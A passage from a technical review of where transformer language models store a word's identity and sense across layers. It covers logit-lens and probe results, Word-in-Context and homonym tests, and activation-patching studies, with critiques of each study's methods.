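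In both kinds of model, the lens is exact at the last layer but already less reliable a few layers earlier. For a given token, Gu and colleagues calculated the direction in which a small change to the hidden state would most increase that token's final score. Halfway through OLMo3-7B, this direction was on average 75 degrees from the one the logit lens uses, where 90 degrees would mean no relation. Four layers before the output, the angle was still at least 41 degrees. A hidden state can therefore favour the next word, in a form the remaining layers will use, well before the lens detects it.

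### Probes for the current word

A trained probe can learn whichever directions a layer uses to represent a word, so it doesn't depend on the unembedding. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) trained linear probes on 25 models to identify a word's lexeme, the dictionary form that "walk" and "walked" share. When the tokenizer split a word, they used the state at its last piece. The table gives accuracy on English text for seven of the models.

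| Model | Start | 25% of depth | 50% | 75% | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.840 | 0.737 | 0.671 | 0.618 | 0.530 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.980 | 0.928 | 0.865 | 0.829 | 0.772 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.944 | 0.817 | 0.694 | 0.792 | 0.728 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.864 | 0.794 | 0.796 | 0.816 | 0.749 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.832 | 0.883 | 0.755 | 0.808 | 0.763 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.916 | 0.952 | 0.769 | 0.808 | 0.781 |
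| BERT-Base | 0.858 | 0.773 | 0.665 | 0.564 | 0.507 |

In GPT-2 and Pythia, accuracy falls throughout the depth of the model. In Gemma, OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5, it is low in the middle, partly recovers by 75% of the depth and then falls again. Llama 3 has a milder version of the same pattern. The four decoders with a recovery were trained on 2 to 18 trillion tokens, while GPT-2 and Pythia were trained on at most 300 billion. The newer models differ in many other ways, so the amount of text may not be the reason for the recovery. A shared embedding table isn't the reason, because Gemma-2-2B has one and Llama-3-8B does not.

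A probe with enough weights can memorise which label belongs to which word. To check for this, Li and Subramani gave every word form a random label and trained the same kind of probe on those labels. The accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on the random ones, which they call selectivity, was small for lexemes. In Gemma-2-2B it was 0.036 at the start and between 0.13 and 0.16 at the other four depths. Subtracting it from the accuracies in the table gives 0.908, 0.685, 0.558, 0.631 and 0.600 for the random labels, so accuracy falls, recovers and falls again for both sets of labels.

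So the probes mostly detect the word form and little of what "walk" and "walked" have in common. That is a problem for a claim about lexemes, but less of a problem here, because the question is about the identity of the word just read.

Probes for grammatical features such as plural or past tense, by contrast, were at least 89% accurate at all five depths in every English model listed above, and 95% accurate at the last layer of Gemma-2-2B. This task is easier because it has a handful of categories instead of thousands of lexemes. But keeping a plural readable is also useful for predicting later words, since a later verb may depend on it.

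Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, found the same pattern with a different probe. Their probe transforms the hidden state with a separate matrix for each layer and compares the result with every row of the model's input embedding table by cosine similarity. In versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, and in two models for comparing texts, the current token was easy to identify in the first layers and hardest around the middle. It became easier again in later layers, then harder near the end.

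This probe may exaggerate the dip. Each matrix has millions of entries, and Rizwan and colleagues typically trained it on about 3,000 sequences of 50 tokens. It starts as the identity matrix, which changes nothing, and a weak penalty keeps it close to that. A layer that stores the word in very different directions from the embedding will therefore look worse than one that stores it in nearly the same directions. Still, Li and Subramani fitted their probes without using the embedding table and found a similar dip.

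The dip may occur because the middle layers replace the word with its meaning. Rizwan and colleagues found little support for this for whole texts. They tested each layer's vectors on standard tasks such as classifying and retrieving texts, and performance on several tasks also stalled or fell around the middle layers. But those tests mostly averaged the vectors over all the tokens in a text, so they may miss what happens to the sense of a single word.

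### How much of the fall comes from training?

The current word might become harder to read with depth simply because every layer adds something to the stream. Kim probed untrained models as a baseline and found the same decline. These models haven't learned to predict the next word, so the decline alone doesn't show that a model is turning towards the next word.

Training does contribute, though. Li and Subramani probed OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B at different points in training. Lexeme accuracy was highest early on and tended to decline as training continued, and the decline with depth remained. The information the probes find seems to come mostly from the stream itself. Probes on the attention outputs of the middle layers identified the lexeme only 20 to 40% of the time, compared with 60 to 90% for probes on the stream.

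Voita and colleagues found that masked models rebuild the current word near the top, which should make the lexeme easier to read there, but Li and Subramani's probes of BERT-Base are least accurate at the last layer. One possible reason is that BERT has another small network between its last layer and its unembedding, which could do part of the rebuilding. Voita and colleagues also looked only at very common tokens, while rare words caused most of the errors in Li and Subramani's probes. The recovery in masked models is therefore less certain than the 2019 result suggests.

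### The preceding token, in one stream and in two

Kim's main probes test for the previous token, so at "bank" in "the river bank", the correct answer is "river". The result is therefore about part of the context rather than the meaning of "bank", even though "river" settles that meaning in this phrase.

In a 12-layer transformer, the probe's loss in predicting the preceding token rose from 2.16 nats at layer 10 to 3.98 at layer 12. The geometric mean of the probability it gave the correct token fell from about 12% to 2%. A guess based only on the current token has a loss of 5.24, equivalent to a probability of about 0.5%, so the last hidden state still contains some information about the preceding token.

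Storing the preceding token helps the model predict repeated text. Suppose "river bank" appears early in a text and "river" appears again later. At the second "river", attention can find the earlier "bank" by its stored preceding token, and the model can predict "bank" again. When Kim switched off the three attention heads that focused most on the preceding token, the loss on repeated pairs of this kind rose by 0.300 nats. Switching off heads that attend little to the preceding token raised it by 0.018. No layer follows the last hidden state, so a preceding token stored there can't be used in this way.

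To test whether depth or prediction causes the late drop, Kim looked at models that store and predict in separate streams. One was SPS, designed by Monea and colleagues. Another, called Sequential, has 12 layers for storing and 12 for predicting, and every predicting layer reads the output of the last storing layer. The table gives the probe losses, in nats, at the last layer of each stream.

| Model | Vector | Preceding token | Next token |
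|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | single | 3.98 | 3.69 |
| SPS | storing | 2.70 | 5.35 |
| SPS | predicting | 4.29 | 3.61 |
| Sequential | storing | 2.03 | 4.8–5.1 |
| Sequential | predicting | 4.45 | 3.51 |
| Guess from the current token alone | – | 5.24 | 5.24 |

After 12 layers, the storing vectors still contain a clear record of the preceding token, so depth alone doesn't remove it. A probe on these vectors predicts the next token only about as well as a guess from the current token. In Sequential's predicting vectors, the loss for the preceding token rises gradually, from 3.44 at layer 4 to 4.45 at layer 12. The drop in the last two layers of the ordinary transformer seems to come from predicting the next token.

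Separating storage from prediction also changes which layers are most useful to read. In a third model, each predicting layer reads the storing layer at the same depth. Kim restricted those reads after training and found that allowing only early storing layers did 2.5 to 5.4 times as much damage as allowing only late ones. In ordinary transformers, though, later positions often make little use of the top layers. Kim's models are small, with 92 million parameters in the transformer and SPS and 184 million in Sequential (excluding embedding tables), and the abrupt drop at layer 11 may not occur at the same relative depth in larger ones.

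### Dividing the depth into stages

Some researchers describe a transformer's layers as a series of stages. Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models. The models kept 72 to 95% of their original top predictions without retraining. Changes to the first layer ruined the output and changes near the end often did serious damage, but changes to the middle layers had surprisingly little effect.

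Lad and colleagues combined these results with other measurements and proposed four stages, as a hypothesis:

| Stage | Main work | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Joining nearby tokens into words and names | Attention goes mostly to the last few tokens |
| Feature engineering | Building up information about the word in its context | Probes improve, but logit-lens predictions stay vague |
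| Prediction ensembling | Turning that information into candidates for the next token | Logit-lens predictions narrow from about the middle |
| Residual sharpening | Removing information that no longer helps | Many neurons lower the scores of particular tokens |

Evidence for the third stage also comes from "prediction neurons", units in the feed-forward networks that strongly raise the scores of a small set of tokens. They begin to appear around the middle of the model and are most common at about 85% of its depth. After that, neurons that lower scores outnumber them. Lad and colleagues found both types by multiplying each neuron's output weights by the unembedding. This method detects neurons that act directly on the final scores, which one would expect to find late in a model. It would miss a neuron at layer 5 that helps the prediction through later layers.

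In *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026) divided the depth into three phases. They trained a lens for every layer of eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models. Each lens transforms the hidden state before the unembedding is applied, so that the result matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. They then found the directions that each lens corrects most and compared them between neighbouring layers. The directions became more stable over roughly the first 20% of the depth, changed little over the next 59%, and shifted again in the last 21%.

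The method partly determines the number of phases, because it looks for one boundary in each half of the model. But Lombardo and colleagues confirmed that the similarity between neighbouring layers rises, levels off and falls in all eight models, so the overall shape is real, though the exact boundaries are less certain.

Their comparison of the two lenses bears more directly on when the vector turns to the next word. At layer 1, the trained lens already ranked the token the model eventually predicted first at 28 to 33% of positions. The logit lens did so at about 1% of positions throughout the first phase, 3 to 10% in the second, and 30 to 50% in the last.

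This doesn't mean that the model has worked out a third of its predictions by layer 1, because the current word limits what can follow it. After "United", for instance, "States" is often a good guess, and a trained lens can learn such pairs without using the rest of the text. The same vector then counts as information about the current word for one tool and about the next word for another.

Gu and colleagues passed the hidden state through the model's own remaining layers, with a restricted form of attention. On average, this gave the model's top token throughout roughly the last 80% of the layers, compared with at most the last 11% for the lenses. But the remaining layers do much of the computation in that test, so it shows which prediction a state will lead to, whereas the logit lens shows how closely the state already resembles a prediction.

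### One model under two tools

Li and Subramani studied the same model as Lys and colleagues, Gemma-2-2B, so their results can be compared. The logit lens switches from showing the current word to showing the next near layer 17. In this model, the lexeme probe identifies the current word more accurately after that switch than shortly before it, with 79% accuracy between layers 19 and 20 compared with 69% at layer 13. Even at the last layer, where the lens shows only predictions of the next word, the probe identifies 73% of the lexemes.

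The vector can therefore carry information about both words at once. Over the late layers, the prediction of the next word moves into the directions that the unembedding reads, while information about the current word can remain in other directions. The logit lens detects this move but can entirely miss the information that remains about the current word.

In the decoders these studies examined, the current word is easier to identify in the first quarter of the layers than at the end, and the predicted next word can be decoded with the unembedding only in late layers. The last few layers also make the current word and the one before it harder to identify, as expected from training to predict the next word.

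The depth of the turn is much less consistent, varying between words in one sentence and between models. If it is expressed as a percentage of one model's layers, that percentage can't be applied to another model. Lombardo and colleagues found that their last phase takes about the same number of layers in deep models as in shallow ones, so it fills a smaller share of a deeper model. The recovery after the middle appears in the newer models but not in GPT-2 or Pythia. How strongly the logit lens detects the current word in the early layers can depend on whether the model uses the same embedding table for input and output.

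None of this shows at which layer a word's meaning is easiest to read. "Bank" is the same token in "the river bank" and "the savings bank", so a probe could identify the token perfectly at a layer that doesn't separate the two senses. The token could also become harder to identify as its sense became clearer, if the vector at "bank" moved towards "shore" in one phrase and "lender" in the other.

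## How well do the vectors separate the senses of a word?

Several tests measure whether a word's vectors are more similar when its sense is the same than when it differs.

### The Word-in-Context test

The Word-in-Context test, which Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados published in 2019, consists of pairs of sentences that share a word, and the task is to decide whether the word has the same sense in both. Guessing matches the official answer on 50% of pairs, and people match it on about 80%.

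A researcher can use hidden states to judge whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, without training a classifier. The method calculates the cosine similarity between the word's hidden states in the two sentences, both taken from the same layer. If the similarity is above a threshold, the answer is "same", and otherwise it is "different".

Suppose each state had only two entries, with (3, 4) for "the river bank", (4, 3) for "the muddy bank" and (5, 0) for "the savings bank". The cosine similarity is 24/25 = 0.96 for the river and muddy banks, and 15/25 = 0.6 for the river and savings banks. With a threshold of 0.8, the method labels the first pair "same" and the second "different". The researcher sets the threshold using separate pairs with known answers.

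Accuracy can be low even when the vectors separate the senses of each word, because the same threshold is used for every word. For example, the similarity between two uses of "bank" might be 0.65 when the sense is the same and 0.50 when it differs, while for "run" the figures might be 0.90 and 0.75. A threshold of 0.6 would wrongly label the two different uses of "run" as the same, and a threshold of 0.8 would wrongly label the two matching uses of "bank" as different. No single threshold would get more than three of the four cases right.

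### Llama 2 and BERT on the same pairs

Liu, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Fantastic Semantics and Where to Find Them*, applied this test to every layer of a 32-layer version of Llama 2, a decoder model Meta released in 2023. They chose a threshold for each layer using 638 pairs and measured accuracy on another 1,400. They also standardised the vectors to reduce the effect of anisotropy, the crowding of hidden states into a narrow range of directions, which makes unrelated words look similar.

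Llama 2 received the text in three forms. In the plain form, the input was "the bank of the river" and the state came from "bank". In the repeated form, the input contained the same words twice and the state came from the second "bank". In the third form, a prompt quoted the sentence and asked for the meaning of "bank" in one word, and the state came from the final colon, just before the answer. The table gives the accuracy in per cent at the best layer, with BERT-large for comparison.

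| Model and input | Best layer | All | Nouns | Verbs | All, without standardising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, plain | 11 of 32 | 63.6 | 66.8 | 58.7 | 60.9 (layer 6) |
| Llama 2, repeated | 8 of 32 | 68.1 | 72.7 | 65.6 | 64.5 (layer 9) |
| Llama 2, prompt | 21 of 32 | 72.7 | 74.5 | 72.1 | 71.1 (layer 28) |
| BERT-large | 22 of 24 | 71.0 | 70.7 | 71.5 | 67.8 (layer 23) |

With 1,400 pairs, the standard error of each overall figure is about 1.2 points. The 1.7-point gap between the prompt and BERT could therefore be due to chance, but the 4.5-point gap between plain and repeated text probably is not. Standardising also moved the best layer from 6 to 11 for plain text and from 28 to 21 for the prompt.

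Llama 2 scores highest with the prompt, but the state is taken at the colon, not at "bank". By then the model has processed the question, and attention can combine the word with everything else in the sentence. The result shows that Llama 2 can often work out the sense when prompted, but not that the vector at "bank" already contained it.

### Missing context and prediction

The score for plain text is low partly because a decoder's state at a word can't depend on later words. The state at "bank" therefore can't reflect the words that distinguish "the bank of the river" from "the bank to save money". In the test, 19.2% of the verbs and 14.3% of the nouns are the first word of their sentence. If both sentences in a pair start with the word, its two states are identical, and the method always labels the pair "same", even when the senses differ.

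Repeating the sentence largely fixes this, because attention at the second "bank" can draw on the whole first copy, including "river". Overall accuracy rose from 63.6% to 68.1%, a gain of 4.5 points. In the table, the gains appear larger for both nouns (5.9 points) and verbs (6.9), which is inconsistent because the overall gain should lie between them. Perhaps each column uses its own best layer.

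For both plain and repeated text, accuracy rose at first and then fell in the higher layers, though it was still above chance at the last layer. Missing context can't explain the decline in the repeated text, because the whole sentence is available from the start of the second copy. Liu and colleagues attribute the decline to a shift from computing the current word's meaning in the lower layers to predicting the next word in the higher ones.

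Predicting the next word could lower the score. For example, "bank" may have the same sense in two sentences but be followed by "of" in one and "was" in the other. As the two states turn into predictions of these words, they become less similar. The method then classifies the senses as different, even if both states still contain the shared sense.

BERT-large did best at layer 22 of 24. When the text is repeated, Llama 2 also has access to the whole sentence, so the training target becomes a more likely reason for the difference in their best layers. But the models also differ in size and training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the target's effect.

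Feng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Look at the Other Side*, supplied the missing context another way. They studied versions of Llama 2 and a smaller relative, Sheared-Llama, in which attention can draw on later words as well as earlier ones. These models had also been trained further to restore masked tokens. On the Word-in-Context test, the change improved Llama 2's performance but worsened Sheared-Llama's.

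Part of the reason may be that the change weakened the models' use of earlier words. In another test, Feng and colleagues tried to read from each word's vector whether the subject of the sentence was a living thing. In the smaller model with two-way attention, accuracy fell with distance from the subject, whereas in the original version of that model it stayed fairly stable after the subject.

Models scored best on the Word-in-Context test after a further stage of training called contrastive learning, which teaches a model to give similar vectors to matching texts and dissimilar ones to others. After this stage, Sheared-Llama did better than both sizes of BERT when cosine similarity was the classifier's only input. Access to later words is therefore not enough if the model hasn't learned to use them well. But Feng and colleagues took vectors only from the last layer, so their results for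 the original models may understate what earlier layers contain.

### A sense one position early

In the repeated text, Liu and colleagues also tested the state at the word just before the second "bank", when the model has read "the bank of the river the" but not yet the repeated word. Accuracy there rose with depth, much as it did for the prompt, while accuracy at "bank" itself rose and then fell. They call the rise monotonic, but the prompt's best layer was 21 of 32, so at least that curve must level off or dip after layer 21.

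This fits the vectors' shift from representing the current word to predicting the next one. The vector at "the" turns into a prediction of "bank", and the vector at "bank" into a prediction of "of". In the late layers, a word's sense may therefore be easier to read from the vector one position before the word than from the vector at the word itself.

Predicting "bank" doesn't require information about its sense, because the unembedding has the same row for both senses. If the state at "the" reflects the sense, it contains more than that prediction needs. The similarity may also come from the topic. Two sentences about rivers could have similar states at many positions, and pairs that use "bank" in the same sense are probably more likely to share a topic. Reading the states two or three words before "bank" would help distinguish these explanations, but the experiment had no such control.

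An older kind of language model, the LSTM, shows a similar pattern. *Putting words in context* (2019) tried to recover information about a word from the hidden states of a three-layer LSTM. Recovery from the state at the word got worse in layers closer to the output, while recovery from the state just before the word improved, though it was harder overall.

A word's sense can be read before the word appears only if the earlier text makes the word fairly predictable. Repetition makes it almost perfectly predictable, but ordinary text often doesn't make it predictable enough. Feng and colleagues used five-word sentences like "The lawyer questioned the judge" and tried to predict a property of one word, such as whether a noun refers to a living thing, from the vector at each position. With the original Llama models, they had severe difficulty predicting the property from positions before the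 word.

### The best layer in other models

The best layer for Llama 2 is not the best layer for decoders in general. In *Exploring Layer-wise Representations of English and Chinese Homonymy in Pre-trained Language Models*, Ma, Xie and colleagues (2025) compared 21 models on homonyms, words with two unrelated meanings. They had GPT-4o write ten sentences for each meaning of each English homonym, then compared the word's vectors within and across meanings.

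They replaced cosine similarity with an angle, because equal steps in the cosine do not correspond to equal steps in the angle. Their similarity is 90 degrees minus the angle between two vectors. They corrected it with a baseline from randomly chosen words in the same sentences, then calculated

D = (same-sense similarity − its baseline) − (cross-sense similarity − its baseline)

For example, a cosine of 0.9 corresponds to an angle of about 26 degrees, and a cosine of 0.7 to about 46 degrees. If these are the averages for the same sense and for different senses, respectively, and the baselines are equal, D is about 20. A D of 0 would mean the vectors don't separate the senses. The table gives the best layer and its D for 12 of the models on English text.

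| Model | Type | Best layer | Depth | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | encoder | 7 of 12 | 58% | 18.5 |
| BERT-large | encoder | 15 of 24 | 63% | 20.8 |
| RoBERTa-large | encoder | 21 of 24 | 88% | 13.0 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | encoder | 12 of 24 | 50% | 25.3 |
| GPT-2 | decoder | 9 of 12 | 75% | 9.6 |
| GPT-2 XL | decoder | 48 of 48 | 100% | 15.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | decoder | 4 of 16 | 25% | 14.8 |
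| Llama-3.2-3B | decoder | 6 of 28 | 21% | 16.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | decoder | 6 of 32 | 19% | 16.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | decoder | 8 of 28 | 29% | 15.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | decoder | 14 of 36 | 39% | 14.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | decoder | 8 of 28 | 29% | 14.0 |

Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 separate the senses best in the first 40% of their layers, as Llama 2 does. GPT-2 XL, also a decoder, separates them best at its last layer. It has 1.5 billion parameters, about as many as the smallest Llama and Qwen models tested, so size doesn't explain the difference.

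Decoder and encoder scores are hard to compare directly because Ma and colleagues did not repeat the sentences, so clues after the word could help only the encoders. RoBERTa-large still had a lower D than the best Llama models, which shows that access to the whole sentence does not guarantee better separation.

*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) used a different cosine-based score, which is lower when a model separates senses more strongly. It reports scores for every fifth layer of LLaMA-2-13B up to layer 20 of 40. The score fell from 0.91 at layer 0 to 0.26 at layer 10, then rose to 0.48 at layer 20. For Pythia-12B, another decoder, the lowest score among those layers was 0.36, at layer 15 of 36. GPT-2 and GPT-2 Medium had their lowest scores at the last layer, later than Ma and colleagues found for the same models.

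Within the Llama family, the tests give fairly similar results. The states at the word separate its senses best between about a fifth and a third of the way through the model. Results across families are less consistent, and even for a single model the best layer depends on the test. For BERT-large, the best layer was 22 on the Word-in-Context pairs and 15 on the homonyms.

Separation also varies with the language of the test. Ma and colleagues found that D for Llama-3.1-8B peaked at layer 24 for Chinese homonyms, compared with layer 6 for English. But the Chinese peak was only 6.7, less than half the English one, and with such weak separation the exact layer is probably less reliable.

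### Is prediction the reason for the decline?

GPT-2 XL separates senses best at its last layer, so training to predict the next token doesn't always make late layers worse at it. Separation also declines in encoders, which don't have to predict the next word. DeBERTa-v3-large did best halfway through its layers. In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, the encoder ELECTRA scored lowest at layer 6 (0.25) and rose to 0.54 by layer 11, the last.

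In *Evaluating Contextualized Representations of (Spanish) Ambiguous Words*, Rivière, Beatty-Martínez and Trott (2024) tested 12 encoders by comparing the similarity of a noun's vectors in two sentences with people's ratings of how related the noun's meanings were. In the BERT and RoBERTa models, agreement with the ratings rose until about the middle layer and then stayed level. In the ALBERT models, which are also trained to restore masked tokens, it rose and then fell in the last layers.

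So next-token prediction may well contribute to the decline in Llama 2, but it can't explain all such declines. Encoders also have to turn their last states into an output, which could reduce the separation of senses too. To isolate the effect of the training target, researchers would need models that differ only in that target, like the six-layer models that Voita and colleagues compared for word identity.

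Grammar may also explain part of the early peaks. Half of the homonyms Ma and colleagues used have meanings in different parts of speech, such as "fly" the insect and "fly" the verb. Nearly all the models separated these better than homonyms such as "bank", whose two meanings are both nouns. In English, this advantage was usually greatest at an earlier layer than the one with the best D. An early layer can therefore seem to separate meanings when it is partly separating nouns from verbs. Word-in-Context pairs avoid this problem because the word has the same part of speech in both sentences.

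### A probe trained on sense labels

Rizwan and colleagues trained linear probes to predict word senses in Gemma 3 12B, a decoder Google released in 2025. They used SemCor, a collection of texts in which annotators marked the sense of each word, and limited the answers to the 1,000 most frequent senses. A trained probe, unlike a cosine threshold, can give more weight to the directions that matter for sense.

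Accuracy dipped in the middle layers and partly recovered in the second half of the model, but the late layers did no better than the early ones. This was true of both the base model and the version Google trained to follow instructions. Llama 3 has a different curve in the homonym test, where D peaks early, falls in the middle layers, and then rises to a smaller peak.

The probe, though, chooses among senses of many words, so it can often succeed by recognising the word and picking its most common sense. If most occurrences of "bank" in the corpus were financial, a probe that detected only the token would usually be right. In earlier tests by the same team, the current token was also hardest to identify around the middle and then became easier again. The dip in the sense probe's performance may therefore come partly from difficulty identifying the word. Comparing the probe with one that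 always picks each word's most common sense would show how much.

The Word-in-Context and homonym tests compare uses of the same word, so recognising the word doesn't help. This makes them better evidence about sense, even though they rely on similarity between whole vectors. None of these measurements shows that a model uses the separation between senses in its vectors. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) makes this criticism of the studies by Ma and Rivière.

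### Shades of meaning and unambiguous words

Labelling two uses of a word only as "same sense" or "different sense" leaves out how different the senses are. Rivière and colleagues used the Spanish noun "aceite" (oil) in sentences about olive oil, cooking oil, motor oil and car oil. Olive oil and cooking oil count as the same sense, while olive oil and motor oil count as different senses. A river bank and a savings bank would also count as different senses, although they have less in common than olive oil and motor oil.

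They therefore asked 131 native speakers to rate how related the meanings were in 812 sentence pairs, from 1 (totally unrelated) to 5 (same meaning). Pairs with the same sense averaged 4.35 and pairs with different senses 2.11. In Spanish, the words that settle the sense usually follow the noun, as "de oliva" does here. A decoder would have identical states at the noun in both sentences, so the team tested only encoders.

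One of them was BETO, a 12-layer Spanish version of BERT. The similarity between its vectors best distinguished same-sense from different-sense uses of a word at layer 6. It matched the ratings best at layer 12, where it accounted for 36% of their variation, compared with 35% at layer 7. The layer that best separates senses is therefore not necessarily the one that best reflects how related they are.

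The sense labels alone accounted for 61% of the variation in the ratings, far more than BETO's vectors did. Adding the vectors raised this to 66%. Compared with people's ratings, all 12 encoders systematically underestimated how related uses with the same sense are and overestimated how related uses with different senses are. People also distinguished degrees of relatedness that the labels don't record. Haber and Poesio, in *Patterns of Polysemy and Homonymy in Contextualised Language Models*, likewise found that people's judgements of related senses fall on a continuum.

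A word's meaning can also vary within a single sense. "Apple" has the same dictionary sense in "she bit into the apple" and "the apple had rotted", but the first apple is probably firm and the second soft. A vector that reflected this would have to differ between the sentences, and the Word-in-Context test would count a large difference as an error. Wang and Zhang (2022), in *Lost in Context?*, measured how much vectors vary within one sense and found that they can be highly consistent across contexts. That consistency helps on a test of sense, but it could also mean that the vectors capture little of how one apple differs from another.

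Properties of unambiguous words can also be easy to read in early layers. The forum post *I have been poking around with LLMs, and I found some results* describes a classifier trained on Llama-3.2-3B's hidden states for short texts such as "An apple" to predict whether the object was edible. Layers 2 to 7 of 28 gave the best results, and Ma and colleagues found the best separation of homonyms in the same model at layer 6. But apples are normally edible in any context, so the classifier may rely mainly on what the model associates with the word in general.

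Ratings of words in particular contexts are a better test. Feng and colleagues used people's ratings of how concrete a word is in a given sentence and how strongly its meaning there involves each of 11 domains of sensation and action, such as vision and hearing. Small networks trained on the last layer of Llama 2 and Sheared-Llama predicted these ratings about as well as networks trained on BERT. So the last hidden state of a decoder can still contain a lot of information about the current word's meaning, although the word's identity probably accounts for part of the score.

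## Is the meaning lost in late layers or hidden from the measure?

In Llama and Qwen models, two senses of a word look less distinct in late layers than in earlier ones. The late layers may discard the difference or keep it in a form that hardly affects the similarity between whole vectors. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra argue in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* that the late layers keep the difference.

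They tested GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B on pairs of sentences that use one word in two senses. Some of the words were homonyms such as "bank", and others, such as "mouse", had gained a newer sense from an older one. At each layer, they measured the cosine distance between the word's two hidden states, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity. They also applied the logit lens to both states and calculated the KL divergence between the resulting predictions, P and Q:

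D = Σₖ Pₖ · log(Pₖ / Qₖ)

KL divergence is 0 when the two predictions are the same and large when Q gives very low probabilities to tokens that are likely under P. The table gives cosine distances for the homonyms, as means for GPT-2 and medians for the other two models.

| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.069 | 0.215 | 0.167 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
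| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.42 |

In all three models, the distance rose and then partly fell, while the KL divergence kept rising. In GPT-2 the divergence averaged 2.1 nats in the early layers, 10.7 in the middle and 16.5 in the late ones. Words like "mouse" gave nearly the same pattern.

Scott and colleagues' figures don't quite support their conclusion that the predictions are furthest apart where the states are closest together. In GPT-2 and Qwen, the states are closest in the early layers. In Qwen, the distance also rises again at the end, to a median of 0.50 at the last layer, close to the 0.53 for all other layers.

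The rise in KL divergence is also partly due to the logit lens. GPT-2 uses the same table for embedding and unembedding, so in the early layers the lens tends to predict "bank" in both sentences, and the two predictions agree. In the late layers, the divergence may be too high. A value of 16 nats roughly means that the most likely tokens in one sentence have a probability of one in ten million in the other, which is hard to believe after an ordinary word like "bank". Scott and colleagues describe multiplying the hidden state by the unembedding but don't mention the final normalisation. If they left that step out, hidden states with large norms would exaggerate the differences between token scores.

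Some of the sentence pairs can't test a decoder. "I need a pen for writing" and "I need a pen for pigs" are the same through the word "pen", so the two states at that word are identical. Scott and colleagues still list the pair as used for all three models.

The rise and fall is not specific to ambiguous words either. As a control, they gave Llama reordered sentences such as "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat", in which the words generally keep their senses. The median distances were only 0.11, 0.22 and 0.19, which they take as evidence that the larger distances for homonyms reflect meaning. But the control sentences share almost all their words, while two sentences about different banks share few, so we would expect the control distances to be smaller anyway. The control distances also fall by 15% from the middle to the late layers, compared with 12% for the homonyms.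 Whatever makes the two senses of "bank" look more alike in late layers seems to affect two uses of "cat" just as much.

### Similar states, different predictions

Two hidden states can point in nearly the same direction and still produce very different predictions. Suppose the last hidden state at "bank" is (10, 1) in a sentence about a river and (10, −1) in one about savings. The dot product is 100 − 1 = 99, and each vector has length √101, so the cosine similarity is 99/101, or about 0.98.

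Suppose also that the vocabulary has only two tokens, "flooded" with the unembedding row (0, 3) and "lent" with the row (0, −3), and leave out the normalisation. In the river sentence the scores are 3 and −3, which gives "flooded" a probability of 0.9975 and "lent" 0.0025. In the savings sentence the probabilities are the other way round. The KL divergence is therefore

D = 0.9975 · 6 + 0.0025 · (−6) ≈ 5.97 nats

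where 6 is the logarithm of 0.9975/0.0025. The first entry of each state almost entirely determines the cosine, but the unembedding ignores it. The second entry barely affects the cosine and determines the whole prediction.

The same principle holds with normalisation. A common version divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries. This is 7.1 for both states, so the unembedding rows would have to be 7.1 times as long to give the same probabilities.

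When two states are compared before the last layer, the layers that follow can also turn a small difference between them into a large one. In *Characterizing stable regions*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) found regions of the residual stream where small changes to a state hardly affect the output. The output changes sharply at the boundary between two regions, so two close states on opposite sides of a boundary can lead to different predictions.

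The reverse can happen too. When Scott and colleagues set Llama's hidden states at a single layer to zero, the distance between the two senses in the layers above fell by only 4 to 14%, but the KL divergence fell by 95 to 100%. A model's hidden states are never zero in normal use, so this may be weak evidence about how it usually works. In GPT-2 and Qwen, both measures collapsed when the zeroed layer was in roughly the first half of the model.

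### Swapping the two states

Scott and colleagues tested whether the late states still matter using activation patching, which copies a hidden state from one run of the model into another to see how the output changes. They used pairs of sentences with the ambiguous word at the same position, such as "The steep bank holds the water" and "The local bank holds my money". They copied the state at "bank" from one sentence into the other at a chosen layer and let the model finish running. The table shows how many of the ten most likely next tokens were then also in the top ten for the sentence the state came from. Each range covers both directions of copying.

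| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 34% | 77–79% | 96–97% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28–34% | 73–78% | 95–96% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 23–24% | 66–69% | 95% |

Scott and colleagues infer that the late states still distinguish the senses, even though the states have become more similar. The architecture and the choice of sentences are reasons to draw a narrower conclusion.

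The late figures would be close to 100% for almost any pair of sentences. The next-token scores at a position depend only on the last hidden state there, so copying this state also copies the prediction. If the state is copied one layer lower, the original sentence can affect the prediction only through the one remaining layer of attention. If a model made different predictions after "the north bank" and "the south bank", swapping the late states would swap those predictions too, even though "bank" has the same sense in both phrases.

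Scott and colleagues also kept only pairs that gave clearly different predictions. For the patching experiment, the KL divergence between the two predictions had to be above 1 nat, and the overlap between their most likely tokens had to be below 40%. This excludes pairs in which "bank" has different senses but the model predicts much the same next word, and those are the cases in which a late layer could discard the sense without making the prediction worse.

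Even in the pairs kept for the experiment, something other than the word's sense may change the prediction. "Arm" is a noun in "She broke her arm playing soccer" and a verb in "They decided to arm the guards", and that alone would lead to different next words. The experiment therefore shows that whatever part of the difference affects the next token survives in the late layers, but it doesn't show that the rest of the sense survives.

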